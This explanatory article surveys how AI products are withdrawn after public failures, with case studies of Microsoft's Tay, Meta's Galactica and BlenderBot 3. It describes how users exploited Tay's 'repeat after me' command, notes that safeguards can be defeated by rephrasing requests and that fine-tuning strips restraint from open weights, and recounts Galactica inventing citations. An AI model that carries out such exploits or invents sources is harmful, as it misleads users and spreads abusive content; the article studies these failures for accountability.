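# How AI products are withdrawn after public failure, from Tay to 2026

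## What it means to withdraw an AI product

A company withdraws an AI product when it removes or sharply restricts a product that the public can already use. Companies have withdrawn chatbots, image generators and single features of larger products since at least March 2016, when Microsoft switched off its chatbot Tay. They restored some of these products after repairs but never brought back others.

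Many of these products rest on a language model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and then writes replies to what people type. No programmer writes the replies in advance, so developers cannot learn how the model will behave by reading its code. They test it instead, often by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposed emergency procedure for AI developers, gives two reasons why tests miss some dangers. Some dangers appear only when the model interacts with real users and other software. Others arise after release, when somebody finds a way to get more capability out of the model or the developer updates it.

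As an invented example, a company called Halden offers a chatbot, Pip, that can also plan train journeys and draw pictures. People use Pip on a website or in a phone app, and a few travel firms connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Three weeks after launch, a user posts screenshots in which Pip insults customers and draws degrading pictures of real people.

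### The forms of withdrawal

Halden can respond in several ways, which take away more or less of the product.

| Form | What happens | In Pip's case |
|---|---|---|
| Switch-off | The whole service goes offline | Nobody can reach Pip |
| Feature pause | One function stops and the rest keeps running | Pip chats but draws no pictures |
| Usage limit | The company caps how, how much or by whom people may use the product | Pip ends each conversation after ten messages |
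| Rollback | An earlier model version or set of instructions replaces the new one | Last month's Pip returns |
| Delisting | The owner of an app store or shop removes the product | New users cannot download Pip's app |

A company can combine these measures, for instance by pausing image generation and capping conversations on the same day. O'Brien and colleagues sort the measures by what they restrict: the users, the frequency of access, the model's capabilities or features, the permitted uses, and the availability of the model itself. Their list runs from blocking one abusive account, which is too small a step to count as a withdrawal, to destroying the model and its data and banning re-release until an independent review approves it. Where a restriction becomes "sharp" is a matter of judgment, but a workable test is whether ordinary users can no longer do something they could do the day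 before.

Lawyers in Europe use the word more narrowly. The EU's AI Act separates withdrawal from recall, though the everyday word covers both (European Commission, *Article 3*). Withdrawal means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting back, taking out of service or disabling a system that already reached "deployers", who are those using it for anything other than private purposes. If Halden cut off the travel firms, that would be a recall under the Act, while stopping a reseller from offering Pip to new customers would be a withdrawal.

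### Repair, retirement and cancellation

If Pip misreads weekend timetables and Halden corrects the fault overnight while the service stays up, that is an ordinary repair. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) contrasts repair with abandonment, an organization's decision to stop developing or using a system because of its harms. Withdrawal overlaps with both. Halden may turn off Pip's pictures to fix them or turn them off for good, and users cannot tell which on the first day.

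Companies also retire products that work, usually because they have something newer to sell. This is commercial discontinuation, and it normally comes with notice. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models and Anthropic at least 60 days, while preview versions at OpenAI and Google may get as little as two weeks. Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved software off retired models. An estimated 82 percent of them came after the shutdown date. Of the late changes that Kim's coders checked by hand, only 40 percent were repairs to software in live use, so the 82 percent figure overstates the damage. Still, if so many programmers miss a deadline they had months to prepare for, a withdrawal without notice will catch nearly all of them unprepared, and the travel firms' pages would fail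 at the same moment as Pip.

Cancellation happens before release. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) calls a decision not to build a proposed system "non-development" and any later decision to stop "abandonment", whether or not the public has seen the product. The release date is a more useful dividing line for studying public failures. If Halden had dropped Pip during red-teaming, no user would have lost anything and outsiders might never have heard of it. Public withdrawals are therefore a skewed sample of AI failures, because they include only the ones that got past testing.

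### Where a company can cut

A company can change some parts of Pip far faster than others. The main division is between model and system, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, illustrates with OpenAI's products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as the numbers that training produces, together with the structure that uses them, and counts everything around them as part of the system.

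Those numbers are the weights. They set the strength of the connections inside the model, and whoever trained it normally controls them. The first round of training takes weeks or months, so no company answers a scandal by training a new model from scratch. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, is quicker, but the company still has to run it and test the result. Rollback is quicker still. If Halden has kept last month's weights, it can load them within hours, though this only helps if the old version does not have the same fault. The faulty weights then stay in Halden's storage, and *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) warns that outsiders may be able to extract data from retired weights.

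Many companies do not own a model. If Halden rents one through an API, the supplier controls the weights, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, and Halden can only choose among the versions the supplier still offers.

The next layer is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives a model before the user's words. Pip's might tell it to be brief and cheerful and to avoid politics. Because the prompt is plain text, Halden can rewrite it in minutes even when the model belongs to someone else, which makes this a tempting first remedy. But the weights do not change, so whatever the new wording suppresses is still in the model, and an inventive user may get the model to produce it. Control of this layer can also matter legally. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese court's conviction of the developers of the app AlienChat for producing obscene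 material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because the parts they had built around it had drawn the material out.

Filters are programs separate from the model. An input filter checks a message before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Halden and its supplier may both run filters, but each can change only its own. Adding a name to a list of forbidden subjects takes minutes, while training a filter to recognize degrading pictures takes much longer. The model can still produce what the filters are meant to stop, and some of it will get through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users sometimes defeat safeguards by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

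Halden uses the interface to control what people see and who can log in. Within minutes, it can remove the picture button, suspend accounts or cap messages. But removing the button does not disable the function behind it. If the API still accepts picture requests, the travel firms' customers can still make pictures, and access keys that Halden forgot to cancel may keep working after it believes the service has closed.

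The last layer is the channel through which people get the product, and someone other than the developer often decides whether to close it. The owner of an app store can delist Pip without Halden's consent. That stops new downloads at once, but copies already on people's phones keep working for as long as Halden's computers respond to them.

Some effects remain even after a product is withdrawn at every layer. *AI Debris* (2026), a study of what failed systems leave behind, lists biased decisions and working routines that depend on the withdrawn system. If a travel firm let Pip judge refund claims, any claim it wrongly rejected stays rejected until somebody reopens the file. Disputed data may also remain. Italy's data protection authority stopped the ChatGPT service in 2023, but Sun and colleagues observe that the personal data at issue may have stayed in the model after the service returned.

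### Hosted services and published weights

Pip's phone app contains no language model. It sends each message to computers that Halden owns or rents, which hold the model's weights, and displays the answer. This makes a hosted service easy to stop. Once Halden stops running the model on those computers, Pip stops working on every phone, website and travel firm's system at the same time, and Halden does not need anyone else's cooperation.

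Deciding to withdraw a model is harder than withdrawing it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will grow reluctant to withdraw a model as more businesses build on it, since a shutdown breaks those businesses' software and may send them to a competitor. They suggest keeping a list of approved customers, such as emergency services, who retain access when everyone else loses it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that withdrawal hinders science, because researchers cannot repeat an experiment on a model that no longer exists.

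If Halden had also published Pip's weights for anyone to download, as developers of "open-weight" models do, each download would be a complete working copy that runs on its owner's machine without any contact with Halden. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the developer of such a model can no longer decide who has access, monitor how people use it or roll back a release, and open-weight models "cannot be retroactively closed". Halden could publish a corrected Pip, but nobody would have to install it. Someone running a private copy could also leave out the system prompt and the filters. The only remaining safeguard would be the restraint trained into the weights, which a little fine-tuning on harmful examples can remove.

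The only remaining option is for sites that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, to take down Pip's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this as a significant barrier to casual misuse but a weak one against determined people, who can find a copy elsewhere. Modified versions also circulate under other names, often without the original conditions of use. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme because they consider its restrictions "largely unenforceable" for such models.

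For open weights, the key decision therefore comes before release. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, some of whose staff helped write their framework. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then opened wider access through an API, and published the weights last. Until it published the weights, Z.AI could still have withdrawn the model completely.

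### Four questions and two clocks

Four questions make it possible to compare one withdrawal with another:

- What triggered it?
- Who made the decision?
- How long did it take?
- Had anyone written a rule for it beforehand?

A trigger may be a user's screenshots, a newspaper investigation or a letter from a regulator. The company, a supplier, a store or a public authority may make the decision. The layer withdrawn or changed is often a clue to who decided, since a store cannot rewrite a system prompt. The rule in the last question is a withdrawal criterion, which states in advance what finding or event obliges someone to act. Halden might have decided before launch that ten confirmed degrading pictures of real people in one day would oblige the engineer on duty to turn off the picture feature. O'Brien and colleagues recommend setting such thresholds early. They would make some automatic,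 for failures that spread faster than people can meet to discuss them, and leave others to human judgment.

The time to withdrawal needs to be counted both from launch, which measures how long the public was exposed, and from the first public report of the failure, which measures how quickly somebody reacted. If Pip opened on March 1, the screenshots appeared on March 22 and Halden turned pictures off on March 24, the counts are 23 days and two days. When the problem is in a later feature or a new version, the first count starts with its release.

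Either count can mislead. Johnson and colleagues plot their cases from the release date, but a long interval may only mean that few people used the product and nobody noticed the problem. The second count leaves out private warnings. If a Halden employee had reported the pictures to a manager on March 10, the company would have had two weeks to act, and outsiders would still credit it with a two-day response.

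What triggered a withdrawal and who decided on it are harder to establish from outside, because most of the evidence is the company's own statements. A company might say "We have paused this feature while we improve it" after an engineer's warning, a lawyer's advice or a call from an advertiser. Johnson and colleagues, who worked from public documents, suspect that some organizations had undisclosed reasons, such as pressure from shareholders or poor financial projections. Chappidi and Singh, who also surveyed practitioners, found that organizations often give up AI systems for reasons that have little to do with ethics. Court files and leaked messages occasionally show who gave the order, but without them the date of a withdrawal is usually much more certain than the reason.

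## Switching off the whole service: Tay and Galactica

Microsoft switched off its chatbot Tay about 16 hours after launching it in March 2016. In November 2022, Meta closed the public demo of Galactica, a language model for science, after about two days. Each company hosted its own service. Neither service came back, except when Microsoft briefly put Tay online again by mistake.

### Tay's launch

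Tay was a chatbot that talked like a 19-year-old American girl. Microsoft's research group and Bing search team built it for 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States, who could talk to it on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. The company wanted to entertain them and to study how people converse. According to the Boston public broadcaster WGBH (2016), Microsoft promised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

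Microsoft had run a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China since 2014. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the apology he published two days after Tay's launch, that some 40 million people used XiaoIce. Its success had made the company wonder whether such a bot would do as well in a very different culture. An essay from Santa Clara University on the two bots cites a *New York Times* description of people who turned to XiaoIce after a heartbreak or the loss of a job. Experience with users who confided in a chatbot did little to prepare Microsoft for a crowd on Twitter that wanted to make one misbehave in public.

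Lee also said the team had "planned and implemented a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. The stress tests were meant "to make interacting with Tay a positive experience", which sounds more like an effort to make Tay pleasant than an attempt to break it. Lee said the team had prepared for many types of abuse, but he published no test results, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the testers tried to make Tay fail.

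Some of Tay's filters were visible from outside. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* mentions prepared answers on sensitive political topics, such as the 2014 death of Eric Garner after police put him in a chokehold. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* cites sources at Microsoft who described filters for vulgarity, but Fortune (2016) reported that the company had apparently put no automatic filter on racist labels and common expletives. The two reports conflict on swear words, but both are consistent with a bot that had filters on a few subjects and very little filtering on the rest.

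### How the abuse got in

On launch day, Wednesday, March 23, Tay praised Hitler and posted many racist and sexist remarks. Users saved screenshots before Microsoft deleted the tweets, so what Tay wrote is not in doubt. The usual explanation, that trolls taught it to be racist, is partly an inference. A vile post from a bot of this kind may be copied from a user, learned from earlier users, or derived from the text its makers started with.

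Copying is the best documented way that users got Tay to post offensive messages. If a user typed "repeat after me" and then a sentence, Tay posted the sentence. BuzzFeed News reported that one user tried to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark and was refused, but then got the remark by using "repeat after me". Tay's prepared answers on sensitive subjects didn't prevent this, because the user supplied the words. Tay could also circle a face in a photo and write a message over it, and people sent it pictures of Hitler.

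On the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, traced how the "repeat after me" trick spread. A thread about Tay opened at 11:00 on the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. For almost six hours, users goaded the bot more or less at random, which amused them but, in Thomas's view, did not corrupt it. At about 16:50, someone stumbled on the "repeat after me" command. Five minutes later, another user posted instructions with a demonstration, showing any reader of the forum how to make Tay post whatever they liked.

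There is much less evidence that Tay learned from users. BuzzFeed News wrote that Tay picked up the insults and began to produce them unaided. Thomas first made the same claim, then withdrew it in an update to the post after finding no sign that text from one user had turned up in a later conversation. In the examples Thomas could trace, Tay had repeated text on command, and trolls had shared images of the replies without the command. Microsoft's slogan makes it plausible that Tay learned from users, but the company declined to discuss the details of Tay's algorithm with the US broadcaster NPR, according to WGBH.

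Copying does not explain all of Tay's offensive replies. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from "adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Nobody had told it to repeat that, and Thomas read it as the ordinary output of a program that joins words it has often seen together. A report from The Verge, reproduced by Zeus News, gives two replies about Caitlyn Jenner, one admiring and one transphobic, and notes that no user had dictated either. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) describes a remark about rape that Tay made to the reporter, who had doubted that it could summarize a Wikipedia entry. Such replies may have been influenced partly by that day's trolls, or they may have come from the "relevant public data" that Microsoft said it had used to build Tay.

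The cause determines which form of withdrawal would have been enough. If Tay was only copying users, Microsoft could have paused that feature by removing one command and left Tay running. If Tay had learned from the trolls, rolling it back to its state on Wednesday morning would have undone the damage, though the trolls could have caused it again. If the fault lay in the original data, neither measure would have worked. Until Microsoft knew the cause, switching Tay off was the only measure it could rely on.

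### Sixteen hours

The technology site eWeek reported that Tay posted its last tweet just after midnight on March 24: "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx". A banner on its website said it was going offline for a while "to absorb it all". Neither message mentioned the abuse. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, an average of about 100 a minute.

Over the next two days, Microsoft's explanation shifted toward blaming a coordinated attack. In one emailed statement, which Snopes (2016) printed, the company presented the trouble as part of learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In another it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On March 25 Lee called it a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, but he also admitted a "critical oversight" and took full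 responsibility for it. Thomas found strangers sharing a trick on an open forum, and "coordinated" is a strong word for that. An attack also doesn't explain the reply to *MIT Technology Review*, because its writer wasn't attacking Tay.

Lee said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was "confident we can better anticipate malicious intent" that conflicted with its principles and values. He gave no test or deadline for this condition and did not say who would judge whether it had been met. The BBC's *Tay* took the condition to mean that the bot would stay off Twitter for the foreseeable future.

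Five days later, on March 30, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. A single mistake could do this because the first shutdown had left both the software and its Twitter account working. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop, posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Know Your Meme, a reference site on internet culture, counts 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, nearly three times the average rate on launch day. Because each looping tweet contained Tay's own username, the tweets filled the feeds of its followers, by then more than 200,000 people. Microsoft took the bot down again and made the account private.

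Microsoft never announced that it had met Lee's condition. In December 2016 it released a successor, Zo, first on Kik, where a bad reply appears in a private chat rather than on a public page. Zo also had problems, including a hostile remark about the Quran to a reporter, but none became a public failure on the scale of Tay's.

Microsoft switched Tay off about 16 hours after launch, but the time from the first public sign of failure is less certain. If 4chan and eWeek used the same time zone, the shutdown came about seven hours after the instructions appeared on 4chan, but some users had received offensive replies without the trick, perhaps earlier in the day. Lee did not say who gave the order. The computing ethics scholars Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky point out in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017) that Microsoft may have acted because of the tweets or because of the public's objections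 to them. They suspect that the company may have left Tay running for as long as it could to learn more, and stopped only under outside pressure. Lee's apology does not confirm this or rule it out.

### Users or design

Lee's account puts the users' attack first and Microsoft's oversight second. That order has some justification. Trolls wrote every word of the tweets that Tay echoed, and Microsoft's similar bots in China and Japan had not faced a comparable attack. *Wired* ran a headline blaming its readers for Tay's behavior.

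Other critics blamed the design. The AI expert Azeem Azhar said that Microsoft should have fitted filters from the start, so that Tay would refuse to discuss words such as "Holocaust" or give a stock reply. MIT Technology Review added that Microsoft should have stopped Tay from repeating comments and that nobody at the company should have been surprised, since people behave horribly online all the time. NDTV, an Indian news site, lists earlier bots that users had corrupted, including Anthony Garvan's 2014 game *Bot or Not?*. Players guessed whether they were talking to a person or to a program that learned from its previous conversations, and the game went wrong after it became popular on Reddit. Thomas quotes another developer whose chatbot turned racist a day or two after going live, mostly because of one user.

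Miller and colleagues make the fullest case that the abuse was foreseeable. Their argument is about "learning software", which they define as any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. An ordinary program's code is fixed at release, and someone on the team can usually trace an error to the lines that caused it. Learning software keeps changing as the public uses it, so even a competent team cannot predict how it will behave next month. They conclude that its developers should expect harmful surprises, even if they cannot predict which ones, and may not plead ignorance when one occurs. The three had already published versions of this warning in 2008 and 2011. They also treat Lee's defense as evidence against Microsoft, because if the company built filters and ran stress tests, it evidently knew that Tay could do harm.

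They call the switch-off "reactive, not proactive" and argue that people at Microsoft should have been watching Tay for at least its first 24 hours. With such monitoring, they claim, the public would have seen none of the offensive tweets, and the trolls, seeing no sign of success, would have thought Tay immune. That holds only if somebody approves each tweet before it appears, which was feasible even at Tay's average of 100 tweets a minute. A reviewer who needs five seconds for each tweet gets through 12 a minute, so nine reviewers at a time could have kept up with the average, and more could have covered the peaks. Microsoft could easily have afforded that, but review would have slowed the replies of a bot whose whole appeal was quick chatter.

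Thomas and the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer think Microsoft failed to delete a rule that made Tay repeat what users typed. In their theory, the rule came from ALICE, an old open-source collection of chatbot rules, or something like it. Ottenheimer, who first spotted the pattern of echoes, argues in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* that nobody had corrupted Tay's learning. Thomas called the fault poor quality control, but conceded that the theory was an outside inference made without access to Tay's code or test results. An anonymous commenter who claimed to have worked on Tay told Thomas that it was closer to a search engine than to AI, but nobody could check that claim either.

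If the leftover-rule theory is right, Miller and colleagues misdiagnosed the worst of the tweets, since a command to repeat something involves no learning. Their conclusion would still hold, and it would need much less theory to support it. Anyone who knew about the command could have predicted how people would use it to publish their words under Microsoft's name. If nobody on the team knew about it, testing should have found it.

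Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher, took a position between the two camps in *Bot authoring is not tool building* (Bryson, 2016). She thought that Microsoft "certainly should have known better", because the state of the art was already of a higher standard, but gave it credit for admitting its mistake. She contrasted Microsoft with a speaker at a symposium not long before, who had denied being responsible for his own Twitter bots. Her verdict seems the fairest, because Microsoft had given strangers the means to choose Tay's words, even though trolls chose many of them.

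### What Galactica promised

Galactica came from Papers with Code, a small group that Meta had bought in 2019 and that ran a website linking research papers to their software. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022), the paper that accompanied the launch, describes a model trained on 48 million scientific papers, along with textbooks, encyclopedias, chemical formulas and protein sequences. Most developers at the time trained on whatever they could scrape from the web, and the team wanted to find out whether a smaller, carefully chosen collection would work better for science. It did on several technical tests. The largest version of Galactica scored 68.2 percent at recalling equations, compared with 49.0 percent for the latest version of GPT-3.

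Meta opened the Galactica demo to the public on November 15, 2022. It advertised a model that could summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate wiki articles and write scientific code, according to VentureBeat (2023). Taylor and colleagues expected language models to replace search engines and become "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge".

### Why it invented papers

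A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text and adjusting its weights when it is wrong, which The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, calls a word-guessing game. It writes by predicting one word after another and adding each to the text. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a finished sentence is true, so the model can produce a false sentence in the usual style of a scientific paper as easily as a true one, and sometimes more easily.

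Galactica could invent citations because of how it learned to write them. Taylor and colleagues enclosed every reference in the training text between special markers, so the model learned to write a reference whenever an opening marker appeared. In a paper on protein folding, for example, the text after that marker usually includes a title with relevant technical terms and the surname of somebody who works on protein folding. The model reproduces a reference it has seen often, but otherwise it writes a plausible one, which may attach a real scientist's name to a paper that doesn't exist.

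Taylor and colleagues had measured how often Galactica's references were right. They asked the model to supply the citation at 1,869 places where a paper had cited another work, and the largest version gave the correct one 36.6 percent of the time. It did better when asked to name the paper that had introduced a well-known idea, scoring 51.9 percent for machine learning and 69.1 percent for other fields. The researchers were pleased with these figures, because the best search program they tried on the 1,869 places managed only 8.2 percent. But the comparison doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. A search program that fails still returns a real paper, which the user can open and reject, whereas Galactica could return a paper that did not exist.

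The demo made this worse. Ross Taylor, the paper's lead author, told Lambert in a later interview, *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, that the team had raised the "temperature" to 0.7. Temperature is a setting for how much chance enters into the choice of each word. The higher value made the prose livelier but the citations less accurate, and the public saw only that version. The paper itself reported other weaknesses. On TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions about health, law and other subjects, the largest model scored 26 percent, which Taylor and colleagues call low. They also write that language models in general need a layer of verification before they are fit for production use.

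Scientists found problems with Galactica's output within hours or days. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried the demo and wrote on Twitter: "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative." Vice collected the complaints and described citations that named real authors but pointed to papers and software pages that did not exist. Black feared "an era of deep scientific fakes", because grammatical text in a scientific style is hard to tell from real science.

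The same article reports that Willie Agnew, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, found that the demo returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS", probably because of automatic filters. Such filters match words and can't check facts, so a medical researcher could get an invented paper on many subjects but no answer on AIDS. Ross Taylor told Lambert that the team had used word filters to avoid offense, but then caused offense by blocking terms that are harmless in context.

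### Two days or three

Vice reports that Meta took the demo down early on Thursday, November 17. That was about two days after the launch on Tuesday the 15th, and *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* also gives two days. The headline of *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) and VentureBeat both give three, which is correct only as a count of the calendar dates on which the demo was up. The criticism began after the launch, so Meta took at most about two days to respond to it.

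Papers with Code announced on Twitter that it had "paused the demo for now" and thanked people for trying it and for their feedback. It gave no reason and did not mention false papers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, linked the pause to misuse: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He argued that people had abused a research tool, much as Microsoft had said of Tay. That defense fits some users, since Taylor recalled people deliberately making the model write absurd articles, but not Black, who had used it for its intended purpose by asking about science.

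A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research, gave VentureBeat a different reason, saying Meta had pulled the demo "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". Pineau said Galactica was a research project, and the public had treated it as a product that would write their papers. That description is fair, but Meta had encouraged that use by advertising a model that wrote articles and summarized literature.

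Taylor has spoken more openly about the demo's launch than about its withdrawal. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2023), Taylor wrote that the team of eight, far smaller than rival teams, had been overstretched and had "lost situational awareness". It had released a base model (one without the later training that makes a model follow instructions) "without checks", and had relied on four disclaimers about hallucinations (confident false statements). The team had also wanted to see what scientists would ask so that it could train later models on their questions. In the interview with Lambert, Taylor called the criticism overblown and said that it had "reached a critical point". Taylor was unsure whether they were free to discuss why the demo came down, but said that the true reasons would astonish people.

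That remark suggests Pineau's explanation is incomplete, but not what is missing. The public trigger was criticism of Galactica's false and misleading output, and Meta made the decision. It is not known which person or department at Meta made it, or whether the small team that built Galactica agreed.

Galactica's falsehoods alone do not explain why Meta closed the demo. On November 30, less than two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also stated falsehoods with confidence. OpenAI left it up, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI had warned of the problem in its announcement, but Galactica had also carried four disclaimers about it. It probably mattered more that Meta had offered its model for science, where an invented source defeats the purpose. Taylor thought Meta's name also counted, because people still associated the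 company with the 2016 US election.

Meta withdrew only the Galactica demo. Taylor and colleagues had published the weights in five sizes, and Papers with Code repeated in its closing message that researchers could still have the models. News reports differ on whether people had to ask for them, but Lambert, speaking to Taylor long afterwards, remarked that anyone could still run the models. Meta could not recall downloaded copies, but it did remove an easy way to use the model, a web page where someone who knew nothing about language models could get a scientific article in seconds. If the purpose was to stop people from being misled, as Pineau said, the web page was the right part to close.

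### No known rule in either case

No public evidence shows that Microsoft or Meta had a rule for when to withdraw a product. In his apology, Lee described filters, user studies and stress tests, but he didn't mention anyone responsible for deciding whether to switch Tay off, or any event that would have required it, such as a certain number of offensive tweets. Companies seldom publish internal rules, so one may have existed. But the apology was meant to show that Microsoft had acted responsibly, so Lee would have had good reason to mention a rule if the company had followed one that night.

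The evidence on Galactica is a little stronger, because two people involved have talked about it. Taylor described a launch "without checks" and a gamble that the team took with the possible criticisms in mind. Pineau said that Meta had not written a guide to responsible use, "which we've learned to do". Neither mentioned a threshold for taking the demo down. Two Australian researchers, Snoswell and Burgess, noted that Meta had dissolved its Responsible Innovation team earlier that year. The team's job was to anticipate harm to society from the company's products, and Snoswell and Burgess thought it might have prevented the misstep. If Meta had a general rule for demos that failed in public, it is unclear what it was, since three months earlier the company had left its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online after it made false and offensive statements.

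Meta restricted access to its next model, Llama. When it launched in February 2023, researchers had to fill out a form to get the weights. LeCun explained that the last time Meta had made a model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face". About a week after the launch, somebody posted a download link for the weights on 4chan.

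## Keeping a failing chatbot online under limits: BlenderBot 3 and early Bing Chat

Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 and the chat service in Microsoft's search engine Bing both produced offensive or hostile replies within days of opening to the public, and both stayed online. Meta launched BlenderBot 3 on August 5, 2022, and defended it three days later without announcing any new restriction. Microsoft opened Bing Chat to selected users on February 7, 2023, and capped the length of their conversations ten days later. Only Microsoft's cap was a form of withdrawal, but Meta's decision to keep BlenderBot 3 running is a useful comparison because the complaints it faced were much like those about Tay.

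### Why Meta wanted the public

BlenderBot 3 was a research chatbot that could talk about almost anything, search the internet for material and keep notes from earlier exchanges. Meta built it on OPT-175B, a language model that Fortune (2022) describes as 58 times the size of the one behind BlenderBot 2.

Meta AI's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), argues that researchers cannot foresee every conversation and that paid testers in a controlled setting do not match the variety of the real world. Meta therefore invited adults in the United States to chat with the bot on a public website, and planned to share the conversations with other researchers. *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues, 2023), a study by members of the same team, lists finding "points of safety failure" among the usual aims of such releases, so Meta was partly looking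 for offensive replies.

As a precaution, Meta used an output filter, which it called a safety classifier, to replace replies flagged as unsafe with a stock answer. Visitors had to tick a box accepting that the bot was "likely to make untrue or offensive statements", as quoted by Inverse, and promising to report such statements and not to provoke them on purpose. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the restriction to consenting adults as a way to reduce harm. The launch announcement gives no reason for the restriction to one country.

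### The first weekend

Meta launched BlenderBot 3 on a Friday. By Monday morning, Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* that it had repeated antisemitic stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. Information Age adds that it claimed Donald Trump was still president. Users also shared its comments about Meta's chief executive.

Meta's Joelle Pineau answered the same day in a note the company placed at the top of the announcement. She called some replies "painful" to see but said public demos were needed to build robust chatbots. She pointed to the tick-box and Meta's safety research, and gave figures suggesting that bad replies were rare.

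The BlenderBot 3 demo was easier to leave online than Tay for two reasons. It replied in private chats, as Tay's successor Zo had on Kik. Meta also planned to collect feedback before retraining the model and putting the new version online, so trolls could not change the model other people were using in the meantime.

### What the flags counted

Pineau reported that users had flagged 0.11 percent of BlenderBot's responses as inappropriate, 1.36 percent as nonsensical and 1 percent as off-topic. The figures came from feedback by 25 percent of participants on 260,000 bot messages, so about 290 messages were flagged as inappropriate. The demo had produced 70,000 conversations by then, which would contain roughly 850,000 bot messages at the later average of 12 per conversation. The 260,000 messages therefore probably come only from conversations with people who gave feedback at least once.

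User flags probably missed most of BlenderBot 3's inappropriate messages. Xu and colleagues later analyzed 2.76 million bot messages from the 15 weeks between launch and November 17, 2022, all from conversations that users had agreed to share. Users had flagged 0.1 percent of the messages as inappropriate. Paid crowdworkers reviewed a sample, with three people voting on each message, and judged 1.1 percent inappropriate. If the sample was representative, about 30,000 of the messages were inappropriate and users flagged fewer than one in ten of them.

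The flags were also unreliable in the other direction, since crowdworkers rated 46 percent of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate "good".

Behrooz and colleagues watched 40 people use the chatbot and interviewed them afterwards. One explanation they offer for the missing flags is that users had to break off the conversation and think about something else to rate a message, which some did not want to do. "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it", one participant told them.

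Trolls account for some of BlenderBot's inappropriate messages. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5 percent of its messages, and about a quarter of conversations met that definition. In those, 2.4 percent of the bot's messages were inappropriate, compared with 0.6 percent in the rest. But ordinary conversations were far more common, and by these figures they contained more than a third of all the inappropriate messages. This means many people who kept their promise not to provoke BlenderBot will still have received an inappropriate message.

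Publicity seems to have made users' behaviour worse. Before the launch, Meta had recruited a smaller group of testers through advertisements, and they were much less hostile than the later public users and talked less about divisive politics. After the press coverage and the screenshots, many visitors wanted to discuss politics, Facebook and its chief executive. Meta had therefore learned rather little from the earlier trial about how the public would behave.

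### From a thumbs-down to a better model

A visitor who disliked a reply could click a thumbs-down and choose a reason, such as "off-topic" or "rude". Training a model directly on such clicks would be risky, because trolls can click too. When Xu and colleagues trained a small version of BlenderBot on everything its visitors had typed, its score on their automatic quality measure fell from 83.3 to 79.0 percent. The method that worked took more steps:

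1. The researchers compared each user's ratings with the predictions of a model trained on other users' ratings, and discarded users who disagreed with it too often.
2. They paid crowdworkers to rate a sample of messages as good or bad.
3. They used both sets of ratings, together with existing collections of safe and unsafe text, to train a "reward model", a program that predicts whether people would call a reply good. It could then rate the millions of messages that nobody had rated.
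4. They trained BlenderBot to make the good replies more likely and the bad ones less likely.
5. They had the new version write fresh replies, rated those as well, and trained it again.

After three rounds, crowdworkers rated 94.4 percent of the new model's replies as good, up from 85.3 percent, and the share of inappropriate replies fell from 1.3 to 0.4 percent. The researchers drew this test from conversations they had judged safe, so it does not measure how well the new model handled trolls. Meta published the improved model in June 2023, ten months after the launch, although it had already given the live demo a better safety classifier.

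### A demo with no known closing date

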